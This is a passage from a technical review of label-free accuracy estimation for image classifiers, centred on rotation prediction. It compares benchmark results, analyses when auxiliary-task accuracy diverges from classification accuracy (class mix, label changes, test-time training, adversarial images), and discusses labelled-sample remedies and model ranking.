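Rotation prediction's fit on CIFAR-10 is close to the 0.816 from the earlier Projection Norm study, and both are well below the 0.95 that Deng and colleagues originally reported. Rotation prediction still ranked the corrupted sets in nearly the right order, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.963 on CIFAR-10 and 0.956 on CIFAR-100, so a user who only wants to know which sets are hardest would lose little by using it.

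Xie and colleagues classify the last four benchmarks as subpopulation shift, where the test images show different subclasses from the training images, such as other breeds of dog. However, they built the test sets from ImageNet-C, a corrupted version of ImageNet. In their scatter plot for Entity-13, each point is one type of corruption at one severity. R² on these benchmarks therefore largely reflects differences between corruptions, and the results show little about how well rotation prediction works when only the subclasses change.

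### Images from other sources

PACS contains seven classes, each shown in photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. Office-Home has 65 kinds of object, also in four styles, and DomainNet has 345 classes in six. RxRx1 contains microscope images of cells from different experimental batches. The figures are again R² averaged over three networks:

| Benchmark | Rotation | Average confidence | ATC | Fréchet distance | COT | MaNo | Rotation's rank |
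|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.849 | 0.437 | 0.486 | 0.548 | 0.857 | 0.891 | 3 |
| Office-Home | 0.832 | 0.768 | 0.480 | 0.600 | 0.829 | 0.855 | 2 |
| DomainNet | 0.588 | 0.671 | 0.507 | 0.678 | 0.895 | 0.902 | 6 |
| RxRx1 | 0.531 | 0.937 | 0.772 | 0.931 | 0.954 | 0.977 | 12 |

In the GdScore paper, Xie and colleagues write that rotation prediction performs well under natural shift but drops dramatically under synthetic shift, from second place to eighth. The drop is in rank, since its fit is nearly the same on corrupted CIFAR-10 (0.840) and PACS (0.849). Rotation ranks high on PACS mainly because most other estimators do badly there. Average confidence falls from 0.916 on corrupted CIFAR-10 to 0.437 on PACS, and ATC falls from 0.926 to 0.486.

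Overconfidence probably explains why estimators that rely on the classifier's confidence do poorly under some shifts. For a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the average gap between confidence and accuracy stayed below 4 percentage points even at the strongest level of brightness corruption. For a ResNet18 trained on one part of Office-31 and tested on webcam pictures, the gap was 44 points. Confidence-based estimators can't do well with errors of that size unless the errors are similar on every test set. Rotation accuracy does not use the class probabilities.

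MaNo beats rotation on both PACS and Office-Home, but its lead depends on a threshold. MaNo rescales the outputs in one of two ways, depending on whether a measure of confidence exceeds this threshold, which Xie and colleagues set at 5. With a ResNet18, thresholds of 0, 1 or 3 lower MaNo's R² on PACS from 0.827 to 0.541, and thresholds of 7 or 9 lower it on Office-Home from 0.926 to 0.777. Rotation scores 0.822 on both benchmarks with this network, so every other threshold they tried puts MaNo behind rotation on one of the two. They give a probabilistic argument for choosing 5 but also cite these experiments, and they acknowledge that the rule is partly heuristic.

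The weak fit on DomainNet is harder to explain. It ranged from 0.568 to 0.609 across all three networks, so one bad training run can't be the cause. DomainNet has far more classes than PACS or Office-Home, and some of its images are quick line drawings, but the experiments don't separate these factors.

On Office-31, rotation prediction's R² was 0.753 for ResNet18, 0.391 for ResNet50 and 0.577 for WRN-50-2. Its average of 0.574 ranked fourth among the nine estimators in the GdScore paper, where the best average was only 0.622. On Camelyon17, which contains tissue patches from different hospitals, rotation's average was higher, at 0.910, but six of the nine estimators did better, including average confidence at 0.944 and Fréchet distance at 0.984.

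RxRx1 shows the largest differences between networks. The R² for rotation prediction was 0.821 for ResNet18, 0.740 for ResNet50 and 0.031 for WRN-50-2. Cells have no natural upright position, which may leave the rotation head with little to learn.

### Why R² can mislead

Like any correlation, R² does not measure whether a line fitted to synthetic sets holds for new data. If a natural shift made every estimate from that line 20 points too high, R² could still be 1.

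Xie and colleagues also tested absolute error by fitting a line to 90% of the labelled test sets and predicting accuracy on the other 10%. This test is easier than real use, because the line is fitted to labelled sets of the same kind as those it predicts. They also left out rotation, so most of the evidence on its absolute errors still comes from the earlier studies.

Another problem is that RxRx1 and Camelyon17 seem to have only three test sets each, while the corruption benchmarks have 75 or 95. Every Spearman correlation reported for RxRx1 is either 1 or 0.5, the only possible values for three test sets when minus signs are dropped, as they are in these tables. A random score would get a 1 a third of the time. R² can also be high by chance, exceeding 0.82 more than a quarter of the time for three pairs of unrelated, normally distributed numbers.

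Rotation prediction's score of 0.910 on Camelyon17 is weak evidence for it, and its 0.031 on RxRx1 is weak evidence against it. The RxRx1 score stands out, though, because all 11 other estimators scored at least 0.82 there with the same network.

Xie and colleagues trained a separate network on each domain of Office-31 and Office-Home (a domain is a part of the collection with its own style or source). Testing each network on the remaining domains gives six pairs of training and test domains for Office-31, which has three domains, and 12 for Office-Home, which has four. The rank correlations for PACS are also consistent with 12 pairs. With so few points, one unusual test set can change R² a lot, which may be why rotation prediction's results on Office-31 differ so much between networks.

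Pooling the combinations also means that each R² value measures how well one line fits results from several networks, whereas the line relating rotation accuracy to classification accuracy is normally fitted to a single network's results. Pooling could worsen the fit, or improve it if a network that learned poor features from a small domain does badly at both tasks on every test set. The published figures don't show which effect is stronger.

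Finally, R² ignores the direction of a relationship. For Fréchet distance on PACS, Xie and colleagues list Spearman correlations of 0.804, 0.622 and 0.832 but an average of 0.337. That average is possible only if the second correlation had the opposite sign from the other two, so a larger distance apparently went with lower accuracy for two networks and higher accuracy for the other. Rotation's averages show no such reversal on any of the natural benchmarks. This consistency is an advantage because a user without labels could not detect a reversal.

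### A larger benchmark without rotation

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares ten estimators on 29 datasets, using 1,444 trained models. The datasets include corrupted images, sketches, wildlife photographs from new camera locations, satellite images, chest X-rays and two collections of text. For each dataset, the benchmark measures how well each estimator ranks a set of models by accuracy. Results can differ when an estimator is instead used to track how one model's accuracy changes across test sets. MaNo had a Spearman correlation of 1 on RxRx1 in its own paper and −0.356 in *ODP-Bench*.

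Yu and colleagues call an estimator effective on a dataset if its Spearman correlation is above 0.7. By a count of their individual results, estimators were effective in 24 of 40 cases on the four corruption datasets and in 78 of 248 cases on the other 25 datasets. They conclude that current estimators handle synthetic corruptions but generally fail under natural shifts.

Yu and colleagues tested ten estimators and found that their effectiveness varied between datasets, for both synthetic corruptions and natural shifts. Nine were effective on the corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but only four were effective on ImageNet-C and two on TinyImageNet-C, where the tests used only the most severe corruptions. Among the natural shifts, nine were effective on NICO++, where the backgrounds change, but none were effective on iWildCam or TerraInc, which both contain wildlife photographs from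 new camera locations.

Yu and colleagues give examples of why they prefer Spearman's correlation to R². On one part of Office-Home, MaNo had an R² of 0.912 but a Spearman correlation of only 0.475, because a few very inaccurate models determined the slope of the fitted line. On the art paintings in PACS, an energy-based estimator had an R² of 0.881 but a Spearman correlation of −0.911, so it ranked the models in nearly reverse order.

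Rotation is not among the ten estimators because Yu and colleagues excluded methods that require additional training. The closest relative they included is neighbourhood invariance, which alters an image and checks whether the predicted class stays the same. Like an auxiliary task, it builds its test from the images themselves, but it needs no second head. It was effective on 15 of the 27 image datasets, including PACS (0.825) and Office-Home (0.912). On RxRx1, Camelyon17 and the chest X-rays, its correlations were between −0.51 and −0.79. We can't infer rotation's results from these, since the two methods test the network differently, but they show that a method can work well on pictures of everyday objects and give misleading estimates on medical and biological images.

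Results on PACS and Office-Home suggest that rotation prediction's main advantage over other estimators is under natural shift. ODP-Bench excludes rotation prediction, so this advantage has not been tested on its natural shifts, which are far more varied than those in any test that included the method.

### The cost of retraining

Because of the training requirement, Xie and colleagues' tables have no rotation figures for ImageNet. To save time, they downloaded publicly available ImageNet models, which had no rotation head. They would have had to retrain only three networks to fill the gap, whereas Yu and colleagues would have had to retrain more than a thousand to include rotation in ODP-Bench with joint training.

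The extra head is tiny, so most of the added computation comes from processing the rotated images. Deng and colleagues' loss uses all four rotations of each training image. The upright copy can serve both tasks, but the network still processes about four times as many images per pass through the data as it would for classification alone. On ImageNet, that means about 5.1 million images instead of 1.28 million. Training on one random rotation of each image would take less computation but give the rotation head a noisier signal.

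The GdScore paper lists rotation as "training-free" in a table comparing the requirements of estimators. The label makes sense only during scoring, when the network's weights stay fixed. The table also lists a special architecture as a requirement for rotation, and this requirement makes the method difficult to use.

Retraining a released model may present bigger obstacles than computing time. It requires the original images and labels, which a company or hospital may not share, and enough detail about the training procedure to reproduce the model's accuracy. It also produces a new network. The accuracy estimated at a new site applies to that network, and the released model could behave differently there. To rely on the estimate, a user would have to switch to the retrained network and lose much of the convenience of a ready-made one.

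Attaching a head to the released backbone avoids these problems but gives the weaker results that Guillory and colleagues found. Zhang and colleagues, who used rotation accuracy to judge features learned without labels, also count the extra classifier and the computation it requires as a drawback. The method also requires access to the network's features, and an online service may return only the model's answers.

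Newer work mostly starts from classifiers that are already trained. Weijian Deng, first author of the rotation paper, is also first author of *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, which compares 12 estimators that all use the classifier's outputs. Deng and colleagues object that many methods based on self-supervision or on agreement between models need several models or a changed architecture. In June 2026, *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* reported absolute errors on ten families of datasets, also without testing rotation prediction. Estimating accuracy without retraining is still not easy, since the paper's new method was off by 6.53 points on average and its closest competitor by 6.72.

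The extra training for rotation prediction is easier to justify for a developer who is about to train a classifier anyway and expects to use it at many sites. It happens only once, and each new site then requires only four passes per image. Projection Norm works on a finished classifier, but it has to fine-tune a copy of the network on every new test set.

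## When auxiliary and classification errors come apart

Estimating classifier accuracy from accuracy on an auxiliary task assumes that the two will keep the relationship they had on the synthetic test sets. This assumption fails if the classifier gets worse while auxiliary accuracy stays the same, in which case the user gets no warning. It also fails if auxiliary accuracy falls while the classifier works as well as before, which makes the estimate too low. Some causes of these failures are supported by experiments, but others are supported only by arithmetic or a plausible argument.

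### Images with no clear way up

A plain ball looks the same at all four rotations, so the network gives the same answer four times and is right once, for a score of 25%. A playing card looks the same after half a turn, so the best possible score is 50%.

Such images do little harm to the accuracy estimate if they are equally common in the synthetic sets and at the new site, because their effect is already included in the fitted line. If their share changes, the estimate can be wrong. Suppose a network identifies 92% of rotations on ordinary images and 25% on balls. If the share of balls rises from 10% to 40%, rotation accuracy falls from 85.3% to 65.2%. With a slope of 1.5 and an intercept of −45 points, the estimated classifier accuracy then falls from 83% to 53%, even if the classifier recognises every ball.

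Photographs taken from directly overhead should cause similar trouble, since a car park seen from above has no top or bottom. If the training images all have north at the top, the network might learn to use the direction of shadows, but rotation accuracy would then depend on the time of day. This argument is untested, because ODP-Bench includes satellite images but does not test rotation prediction. For cells, the poor fit that Xie and colleagues found on RxRx1 is some evidence of the problem, but that collection has too few test sets to be conclusive.

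The auxiliary task can also become too easy. If every photograph had a date printed in the corner, a network that had learned to use such marks would be able to tell the rotation from the date, as it could from the black margins in the aeroplane videos of Sun and colleagues. Rotation accuracy would then be high even if the network could not classify the photographs. Deng and colleagues accept that the auxiliary task has to be well-defined and nontrivial.

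Contrastive accuracy has its own version of this problem, since a batch of near-identical images makes the matching question almost unanswerable.

### Images that arrive already rotated

Images can arrive turned by 90 degrees when software drops the tag that records how someone held the camera. The rotation labels are computed as if every original were upright, so they are wrong for every copy of these images. If 20% of the images are turned this way, a predictor that always identifies the object's actual orientation would score 80%.

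With a slope of 1.5, a 20-point drop in rotation accuracy lowers the estimate of classifier accuracy by 30 points. The classifier may also do worse on turned images, since Deng and colleagues train the classification head only on upright ones, but its overall accuracy can't fall that far. Suppose it has ten classes and is 90% accurate on upright images. Even if a fifth of the images were turned and it guessed on all of those, its overall accuracy would be 74%, while the estimate would have fallen from 90% to 60%.

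This error produces a recognisable pattern. If an image arrives already turned by 90 degrees, a good network predicts 90, 180, 270 and 0 degrees for its four copies, so every prediction is off by 90 degrees. A user could count how often this happens without any labels. The check would not catch images tilted by 45 degrees. It is also only a deduction from how the scoring works, and Deng and colleagues did not test it.

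### A different mix of classes

Suppose a classifier recognises 95% of horses and 60% of dogs, and the network's rotation accuracy is the same for both. Classification accuracy is 77.5% on a test set with equal numbers of each, but 63.5% on a set with 10% horses and 90% dogs. Rotation accuracy is the same on both sets, so an estimate based on it that is correct for the first set is 14 points too high for the second.

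If the network predicts rotation more accurately for one animal than the other, the estimated classifier accuracy can even move in the opposite direction from the true accuracy. With a rotation accuracy of 70% for horses and 90% for dogs, the same change in the mix raises overall rotation accuracy from 80% to 88%. A line with a slope of 1.5 would then predict a 12-point increase in classifier accuracy, although it fell by 14 points.

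A change in the class mix can make other estimators unreliable too. Deng, Suh and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence and Dispersity Speak*, proposed an estimator based on the nuclear norm, which is high when a classifier's predictions are both confident and spread evenly over the classes. Uneven predictions often indicate failure under corruption, because a failing classifier tends to put most images into a few classes. But a good classifier also makes uneven predictions when a few classes dominate the data.

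The team tested the estimator on corrupted ImageNet sets with increasingly unequal class frequencies. It remained reliable when the rarest class was at least 0.4 times as common as the most common one. At a ratio of 0.2 or below, it became unreliable, and average thresholded confidence (ATC) was more stable.

Yu and colleagues tested rotation prediction and several other estimators on sets that differed only in their mix of classes. They sorted the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 by error rate and split them into five test sets of 20. Projection Norm, which retrains a network on its own predictions for the new images and measures how far the weights move, typically overestimated the error on these sets. It did worse than the older methods, including rotation prediction, because it responds to any difference between the training and test images, even one that makes the task easier. They plot these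 results but don't give an error figure for each method.

Adjusting confidence scores for each class can improve accuracy estimates. Li and colleagues tested estimators on heart images with synthetic shifts, using test sets that contained only the two rarest classes. The adjustment reduced the difference-of-confidence estimator's average error from 14.4 points to 5.1, but made almost no difference for ATC (3.2 points against 3.1).

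If the class mix is the only thing that has changed, a user can work out the new mix from the classifier's own predictions. In the example, the classifier labels 95% of horses and 40% of dogs as horses. If *h* is the unknown share of horses, the share of images that it labels "horse" is

0.95 × h + 0.40 × (1 − h).

At the new site this share is 45.5%, which gives *h* = 0.1 and the correct accuracy of 63.5%. The calculation needs no auxiliary task, but it assumes that the classifier recognises the same share of horses and the same share of dogs as before, which a new camera would probably change.

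### Changed labels and new classes

Auxiliary accuracy depends only on the images and the network. If two hospitals have identical scans but their doctors use different thresholds for labeling a scan "suspicious" rather than "benign", the auxiliary accuracy is the same at both, while the classifier's accuracy differs. A better auxiliary task cannot fix this, because the images contain no information about which threshold the doctors use.

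Garg and colleagues prove a more general result for someone who knows the full distribution of labeled training data and the full distribution of unlabeled inputs at the new site. This person can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy at the new site if and only if the available assumptions leave just one possibility there for p(*y*|*x*), the probability of each label given the input.

If p(*y*|*x*) is known, a classifier's accuracy is the average, over the inputs, of the probability that its answer is right. Conversely, if two different versions of p(*y*|*x*) both fit what is known, there is a classifier whose accuracy cannot be determined from the unlabelled data. For each input where the versions differ, at least one class is more likely under the first version than under the second. A classifier that chooses such a class for all of these inputs has a higher accuracy if the first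 version is true than if the second is, and both versions are consistent with the unlabelled data.

The horses and dogs can illustrate this. Suppose that the classifier looks only at whether an animal is tall and calls every tall animal a horse. Among the training images, 95% of horses and 40% of dogs are tall, and the two animals are equally common. It follows that 70.4% of the tall animals are horses and 92.3% of the short ones are dogs. At a new site, 45.5% of the animals are tall. There are two simple explanations:

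| What changed | What stayed the same | Accuracy at the new site |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of horses and dogs (label shift) | The share of each animal that is tall | 63.5% |
| The mix of tall and short animals (covariate shift) | The share of tall animals that are horses, and of short ones that are dogs | 82.3% |

Both explanations fit the training data and the new images perfectly, but the accuracies differ by almost 19 points. Any estimator that uses only this information, including one based on rotation, must produce the same estimate in both cases, so it must be wrong in at least one.

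Garg and colleagues make the same point with two overlapping bell curves. Their claim that the two error rates differ for every classifier is slightly too strong, because the rates are equal if the classes were equally common in training and the classifier's cut-off lies exactly halfway between the curves. The impossibility result still holds, since it needs only one case in which the rates differ.

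Despite this result, a user can calculate the accuracy under pure label shift, or under covariate shift in which every kind of new input also occurred in training, by giving more weight to the labelled training examples that resemble the new data. But the user has to know which kind of shift has occurred. Leest and colleagues observe that most research on estimating performance makes strong assumptions about the source of the change.

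For a rotation line, that assumption lies in the choice of synthetic test sets. Garg and colleagues object that building sets with the right relationship requires considerable knowledge of the shift, which developers may not have before they release a model.

New classes are an extreme case because the classifier cannot label them correctly. If 20% of the images show zebras and the classifier was trained only on horses and dogs, 90% accuracy on horses and dogs becomes 72% overall. The network may still predict the rotation of the zebra images accurately.

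### Classifiers that rely on misleading cues

A classifier can reach high accuracy by using the background. Suppose it separates boats from buses by looking for water, and in its training photographs 95% of boats are on water and 95% of buses are on dry land. This rule gives an accuracy of 95%. At a boatyard where half the boats stand on trailers, the classifier recognises only 50% of the boats. If it still recognises 95% of the buses, and there are as many buses as boats, its accuracy falls to 72.5%. A boat on a trailer is still upright, with sky above and ground below, so rotation accuracy need not change.

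Deng and colleagues argue that predicting rotation makes a network learn the structure of objects, which might weaken its reliance on backgrounds. But a network can also predict the rotation of a boat photo from a background cue, the position of the sky, without using the boat itself.

There is no direct evidence on how often rotation or contrastive accuracy diverges from classification accuracy in this way. The closest evidence is an artificial two-class problem that Yu and colleagues built to test average confidence. Each input has 1,500 features, and the last 500 are always zero in the training data. The correct class is the sign of the sum of the first and last features. Since the last feature never varies in training, a classifier cannot learn that it matters.

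In the test data the last 500 features vary with standard deviation σ. A classifier that had learned to use the first feature perfectly would have an accuracy of

1 − arctan(σ)/π,

with the angle in radians. That is 100% when σ is 0, 75% when it is 1 and 60% when it is 3. In the team's experiment the error rose with σ, but the classifier's confidence stayed the same because its outputs did not depend on the new features.

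Yu and colleagues did not include an auxiliary task, but the reasoning extends to one. An auxiliary head trained on the same data would also ignore the last 500 features. If the answer to the auxiliary question depended only on the first 1,000 features, auxiliary accuracy would stay constant while classification accuracy fell towards 50%. This example counts as covariate shift because the rule that links inputs to labels never changes. The estimate fails because the test inputs vary in ways that the training inputs did not.

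### Training on the test images

Test-time training inflates the auxiliary score because it trains the network on the same images used to compute that score. Suppose it raises rotation accuracy from 70% to 85% but classification accuracy by only 2 points. A linear fit that predicts classification accuracy from rotation accuracy with a slope of 1.5 would then predict a gain of 22.5 points.

Reducing the auxiliary loss can even lower classification accuracy. *MT3* (2021) trained a network jointly on classification and a task in which the network predicts the features of one altered copy of an image from those of another. Reducing the loss on this second task at test time lowered classification accuracy by 0.5 points on average over the corruption types, and taking ten steps lowered it further. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, by contrast, ten steps on the rotation loss had raised accuracy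 by 2.3 points. Joint training alone therefore does not ensure that reducing the auxiliary loss will improve classification.

Barbeau, Fekri and colleagues (2025), in *CTA*, attribute such failures to interference between the two losses. During joint training, the tasks can pull the shared weights in opposite directions. At test time only the auxiliary loss remains, so it can move the features away from those the classification head needs. They cite *TTT++* (2021), a contrastive version of test-time training, for the observation that auxiliary updates can conflict with the main task. They add that severe shifts can make the problem worse.

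In their comparison on the most severe CIFAR-10 corruptions, an ordinary ResNet50 classified 66.0% of images correctly, averaged over 15 corruption types, and TTT++ classified 81.5%. But TTT++ did worse on four of the types, including defocus blur (86.0% against 90.9% for the ResNet50) and zoom blur (88.9% against 92.4%). The networks were trained differently, so the test-time updates may not account for the whole difference.

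Cross-task alignment (CTA) tries to prevent the conflict by first training two separate networks, one to classify images and one to match altered copies of them (the contrastive task). It then freezes the first network and trains the second to produce similar features. At test time, the second network supplies features to the original classification head and continues to train on the contrastive task. CTA's average accuracy on the same corruptions was 87.4%. Barbeau and colleagues did not examine whether contrastive accuracy predicts classification accuracy better after this alignment.

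In *Using Multiple Self-Supervised Tasks Improves Model Robustness*, Lawhon, Mao and Yang (2022) changed the images instead of the weights, making small changes to each CIFAR-10 test image to reduce its contrastive loss. On ordinary images, this lowered classification accuracy from 89.7% to 86.6%. Reducing the losses of three tasks (contrastive matching, rotation prediction and filling in a missing part of the image) lowered it less, to 87.7%. They attribute the smaller drop to several tasks making it harder to overfit to any one of them.

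Other training signals that need no labels behave similarly. *Revisiting Realistic Test-Time Training* (2023) compared methods that keep adapting as test images arrive. Two of them, which learn from the classifier's own predictions, began to lose accuracy after 10,000 to 20,000 blurred ImageNet images. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) trained a language model on 30 competition problems, rewarding it for consistent answers. The reward approached its maximum as the model settled on a single response to nearly every problem. Accuracy stayed high, but a reward that is always near its maximum can't be used to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

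A user can adapt a network and keep its auxiliary score meaningful by holding out some of the test data. *Test-Time Training Can Close the Natural Distribution Shift Performance Gap* (2022) did this when reconstructing images from incomplete measurements. It held out part of each measurement and stopped training when the error on that part stopped improving. Without this, the network overfitted. The equivalent for a classifier would be to adapt on some images and score the auxiliary task on others. Training on the scored images would then no longer inflate the score, but the adapted network would still need a new line fitted between auxiliary and classification error.

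### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial attack makes small changes to an image, usually too small for a person to notice, that cause a classifier to get it wrong. Estimators based on confidence can fail completely on such images, because the attack often makes the classifier confident in the wrong class. Yu and colleagues fitted lines on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and used them to estimate the error rate on attacked ones. The figures are in per cent:

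| Attack strength | True error | Average confidence | ATC | Projection Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 31.4 | 19.3 | 14.6 | 7.2 |
| 0.5 | 67.0 | 17.4 | 12.0 | 22.5 |
| 1 | 96.0 | −0.3 | 1.3 | 31.8 |
| 8 | 100.0 | −6.5 | −2.4 | 28.1 |

At the highest strength, the classifier was wrong on every image, while two of the three error estimates were below zero. The third, Projection Norm, did better but still missed most of the errors. The test did not include rotation prediction.

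Contrastive tasks may give more warning. Mao, Chiquier and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision*, found that attacks aimed only at a classifier also increase the contrastive loss. They show the increase in a histogram without giving an average, so we can't convert it into a change in an accuracy estimate. They attached the contrastive layers to an already trained classifier and measured the loss, whereas CAME trains the two together and counts correct matches.

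Their defence gives a clearer measure of the effect. It makes small changes to an attacked image to bring its contrastive loss back down. This raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 34.4% for a network with no other protection, and by about 2 points against a standard attack for networks already trained to resist attacks. The attack therefore damages some features that both tasks use, but lowering the contrastive loss repairs only part of the damage to classification.

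An attacker who knows about the defence can try to fool the classifier while keeping the contrastive loss low. Mao and colleagues tested this on a network trained to resist attacks, varying how much weight the attacker gives to the second aim. The last two columns give classification accuracy in per cent:

| Weight on keeping contrastive loss low | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
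| 0 | 52.4 | 54.6 |
| 1 | 55.4 | 56.8 |
| 4 | 60.8 | 60.8 |
| 10 | 64.6 | 63.7 |

At a weight of 4, the defence no longer helps, but the attack is also weaker, and the classifier's accuracy is 8.4 points higher than under the ordinary attack. Mao and colleagues conclude that the attacker does best to ignore the defence.

That conclusion depends on what the attacker wants. Hiding errors leaves an attacker with fewer of them, but one who mainly wants the errors to go unnoticed might accept a weaker attack. Mao and colleagues did not study accuracy estimation, so we don't know how far off a contrastive estimate would be at each weight.

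An attacker could also alter only a small share of the images. If 1% are adversarial, auxiliary accuracy can change by at most 1 percentage point, which is well within the normal error of these estimates. But that 1% could include every image that matters to the attacker.

### Checks and remedies

The easiest check is to look at a few dozen of the new images. That is enough to see whether most have a clear upright position, whether many were already sideways, and whether they contain marks that reveal the rotation. This takes no expert knowledge, even for medical scans. A user can also compare how often the classifier predicts each class on the new images and on the training site's data. A large difference suggests that the mix of classes has changed or that the classifier is failing, but it doesn't show which.

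Comparing rotation with another estimator seems like an obvious safeguard, but estimators often make the same mistakes. Yu and colleagues measured how closely the errors of different methods were related for a ResNet18 on corrupted CIFAR-100 images. The correlation between the errors of rotation prediction and those of other methods was:

| Other estimator | Correlation with rotation's errors |
|---|---|
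| Agreement between two networks | 0.80 |
| Entropy | 0.67 |
| Average confidence | 0.67 |
| ATC | 0.65 |
| Projection Norm | 0.03 |

Even when rotation and ATC agree, both may be wrong in the same direction. Agreement with Projection Norm is better evidence, but that method needs about 1,000 test images to work well. None of these methods can detect a change in what the labels mean, because they all use only unlabelled inputs.

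For new classes, Deng and colleagues suggest detecting unfamiliar images and rejecting them before estimating accuracy. Suppose that 20% of the images show new classes, and that a detector rejects 80% of these along with 5% of the familiar images. New classes then make up 5% of the remaining images. If the classifier is right on 90% of the familiar images, its accuracy on the accepted images is 85.5%, against 72% with no detector. An estimate of 90% would then be 4.5 percentage points too high instead of 18. The estimate also no longer covers the rejected images, which someone else has to classify. Rejection doesn't help when the labels of familiar images change meaning or their classes become more or less common.

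The most general remedy is to label a small random sample from the new site, which works for every cause of decoupling provided the labellers use the new site's definitions. In the example where the mix of horses and dogs changed, the line's estimate was 77.5% and the true accuracy was 63.5%. With 100 labelled images, the measured accuracy has a standard error of 4.8 points, so the 14-point gap would be nearly three standard errors and easy to detect.

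Unlabelled images can make such a sample go further. In prediction-powered inference, a user first makes a guess for every image about whether the classifier is right, then corrects the average guess with the labelled sample:

accuracy ≈ average guess on the unlabelled images + average of (truth − guess) on the labelled images,

where the truth is 1 if the classifier was right and 0 if it was wrong. Bad guesses do not bias the result, because the second term corrects them. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) extends the approach to true and false positive rates and the area under the curve, including cases where the labelled and unlabelled inputs have different distributions.

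It is doubtful that an auxiliary task would make the guesses useful. If the guesses correlate with the truth at ρ across individual images, and unlabelled images are plentiful, the best weighting of the guesses reduces the number of labels needed by a fraction ρ². A correlation of 0.7 would save about half the labels, but one of 0.3 would save only 9%. The high correlations reported for rotation and contrastive accuracy are across whole test sets, and the correlation between errors on single images could be much lower.

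A small sample also provides little information about rare classes. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) studies a related problem, in which a classifier outputs a list of possible classes that must include the correct one at a specified rate for every class. The paper finds that if the shift is unrestricted, labelled training data and unlabelled new inputs are not enough, but a labelled sample from the new site is. For *K* classes and an error tolerance of ε, the number of labels needed grows in proportion to K log K / ε². Going from 10 classes to 100 therefore requires 20 times as many labels, and halving the tolerance requires four times as many. Checking overall accuracy takes far fewer labels, since the number needed does not depend on the number of classes.

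Labels also go out of date. A sample from March gives no information about a scanner the hospital installs in April. Auxiliary accuracy takes little compute to measure every day, so a sudden change in it could prompt someone to label a new sample. Seeing no change is much weaker evidence, because a different mix of classes, a new definition of a label or a misleading background can lower classification accuracy without affecting auxiliary accuracy.

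## Whether auxiliary accuracy can rank different models

Each line in the earlier sections describes one network across many test sets and estimates where it classifies well. A hospital choosing between several networks needs to compare them on the same set of images. Auxiliary accuracy can be a poor guide to that choice even when it predicts well how each network's accuracy varies across test sets.

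### Five networks on the same images

Deng and colleagues trained five networks on CIFAR-10 with the rotation task and list both accuracies, in per cent, on the ordinary test set. The last column is each network's own correlation across the synthetic test sets:

| Network | Classification | Rotation | r across test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 92.53 | 91.32 | 0.990 |
| VGG-19 | 92.51 | 92.07 | 0.987 |
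| ResNet-26 | 92.84 | 87.84 | 0.975 |
| ResNet-44 | 93.73 | 88.81 | 0.981 |
| DenseNet-40-12 | 94.75 | 91.28 | 0.981 |

Within each network, rotation accuracy and classification accuracy have a strong linear relationship across test sets. Across the five networks, however, the correlation between the two is about −0.04, a figure calculated from Deng and colleagues' table that they do not report themselves. VGG-19 is the best of the five at rotation and the worst at classification. Choosing the network with the higher rotation accuracy would select the worse classifier in seven of the ten possible pairs.

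Five networks are too few to show that the two accuracies are unrelated in general, since a 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from roughly −0.9 to 0.9. The result also depends on the two VGG networks, which predict rotation better than the ResNets but classify slightly worse. Without them, *r* is 0.98 for the remaining three networks and 0.70 for the same designs on CIFAR-100, although a correlation over three points means very little.

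### Why each network needs its own line

For network *j* on test set T, the relationship is

a_cls(j, T) = w₁(j) × a_rot(j, T) + w₀(j) + ε(j, T).

A high correlation across test sets keeps the error ε small, but two networks with equally high correlations can still have very different slopes w₁ and intercepts w₀.

VGG-19 and ResNet-26, for example, classify almost equally well, but their rotation accuracies are 4.2 points apart. Suppose VGG-19's line has a slope of 1.5 (an invented figure) and passes through its point in the table. Using that line to estimate ResNet-26's classification accuracy gives 86.2%, which is 6.7 points too low.

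To compare networks properly, a user has to fit a line for each one and compare the resulting accuracy estimates. Even then, the errors in those estimates may be larger than the differences between the networks. The five classification accuracies span only 2.2 points, while the rotation line's estimate for CIFAR-10.1 was off by 3.7 points.

Errors in the accuracy estimates cancel out in a comparison only if they are the same for every network, and there is no reason to expect that. In the DataCV competition, the rotation baseline's errors on CIFAR-10.1 were 7.3 points for one network and 16.7 for the other, so the estimated gap between the two was wrong by at least 9.4 points.

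### Five hundred architectures

A much larger experiment, however, suggests that auxiliary accuracy can rank different models. In *Are Labels Necessary for Neural Architecture Search?*, Liu, Dollár and colleagues (2020) sampled 500 network designs from each of two standard collections of possible designs. They trained one copy of each design from scratch on an auxiliary task and another on classification, then compared the rankings. The Spearman correlation was typically above 0.8 on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with rotation, jigsaw and colorization as the auxiliary tasks.

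The ranking also carried over between datasets. In one of the two collections, the designs' auxiliary accuracy on CIFAR-10 had a correlation of about 0.8 with their classification accuracy on ImageNet. Their classification accuracy on CIFAR-10, which requires labels to measure, had a higher correlation of 0.90.

One likely reason for the contrast with the five networks is the range of quality. Liu and colleagues sampled designs at random, so theirs included poor ones, while Deng and colleagues used established designs that all classify well. If the scatter around a line stays the same while the spread of the predictor shrinks to a fraction *u* of its former size, a correlation of *r* becomes

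r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

With *r* at 0.8 and *u* at one quarter, this is 0.32. Liu and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for their results, which were generally better in the collection with more varied designs. Rotation accuracy may therefore be useful for ruling out bad designs but much less useful for choosing among good ones.

The training also differed. Liu and colleagues trained a separate copy of the network for each task, and on ImageNet they made only five or ten passes through the data to save computation. Their result is about how well a network design could perform. It doesn't show which of several finished classifiers works best, let alone which will stay accurate on images from a new camera.

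### Ranking frozen features

In *SelfAugment*, Reed, Metzger and colleagues (2020) used rotation prediction to evaluate networks that had learned their features without labels. They trained ResNet-50 networks with MoCo, a contrastive method, varying the image augmentations and the length of training. They then froze each backbone and attached two single-layer heads, one to predict rotation and one to classify images. The classification head, called a linear probe, measures how useful the features are for classification.

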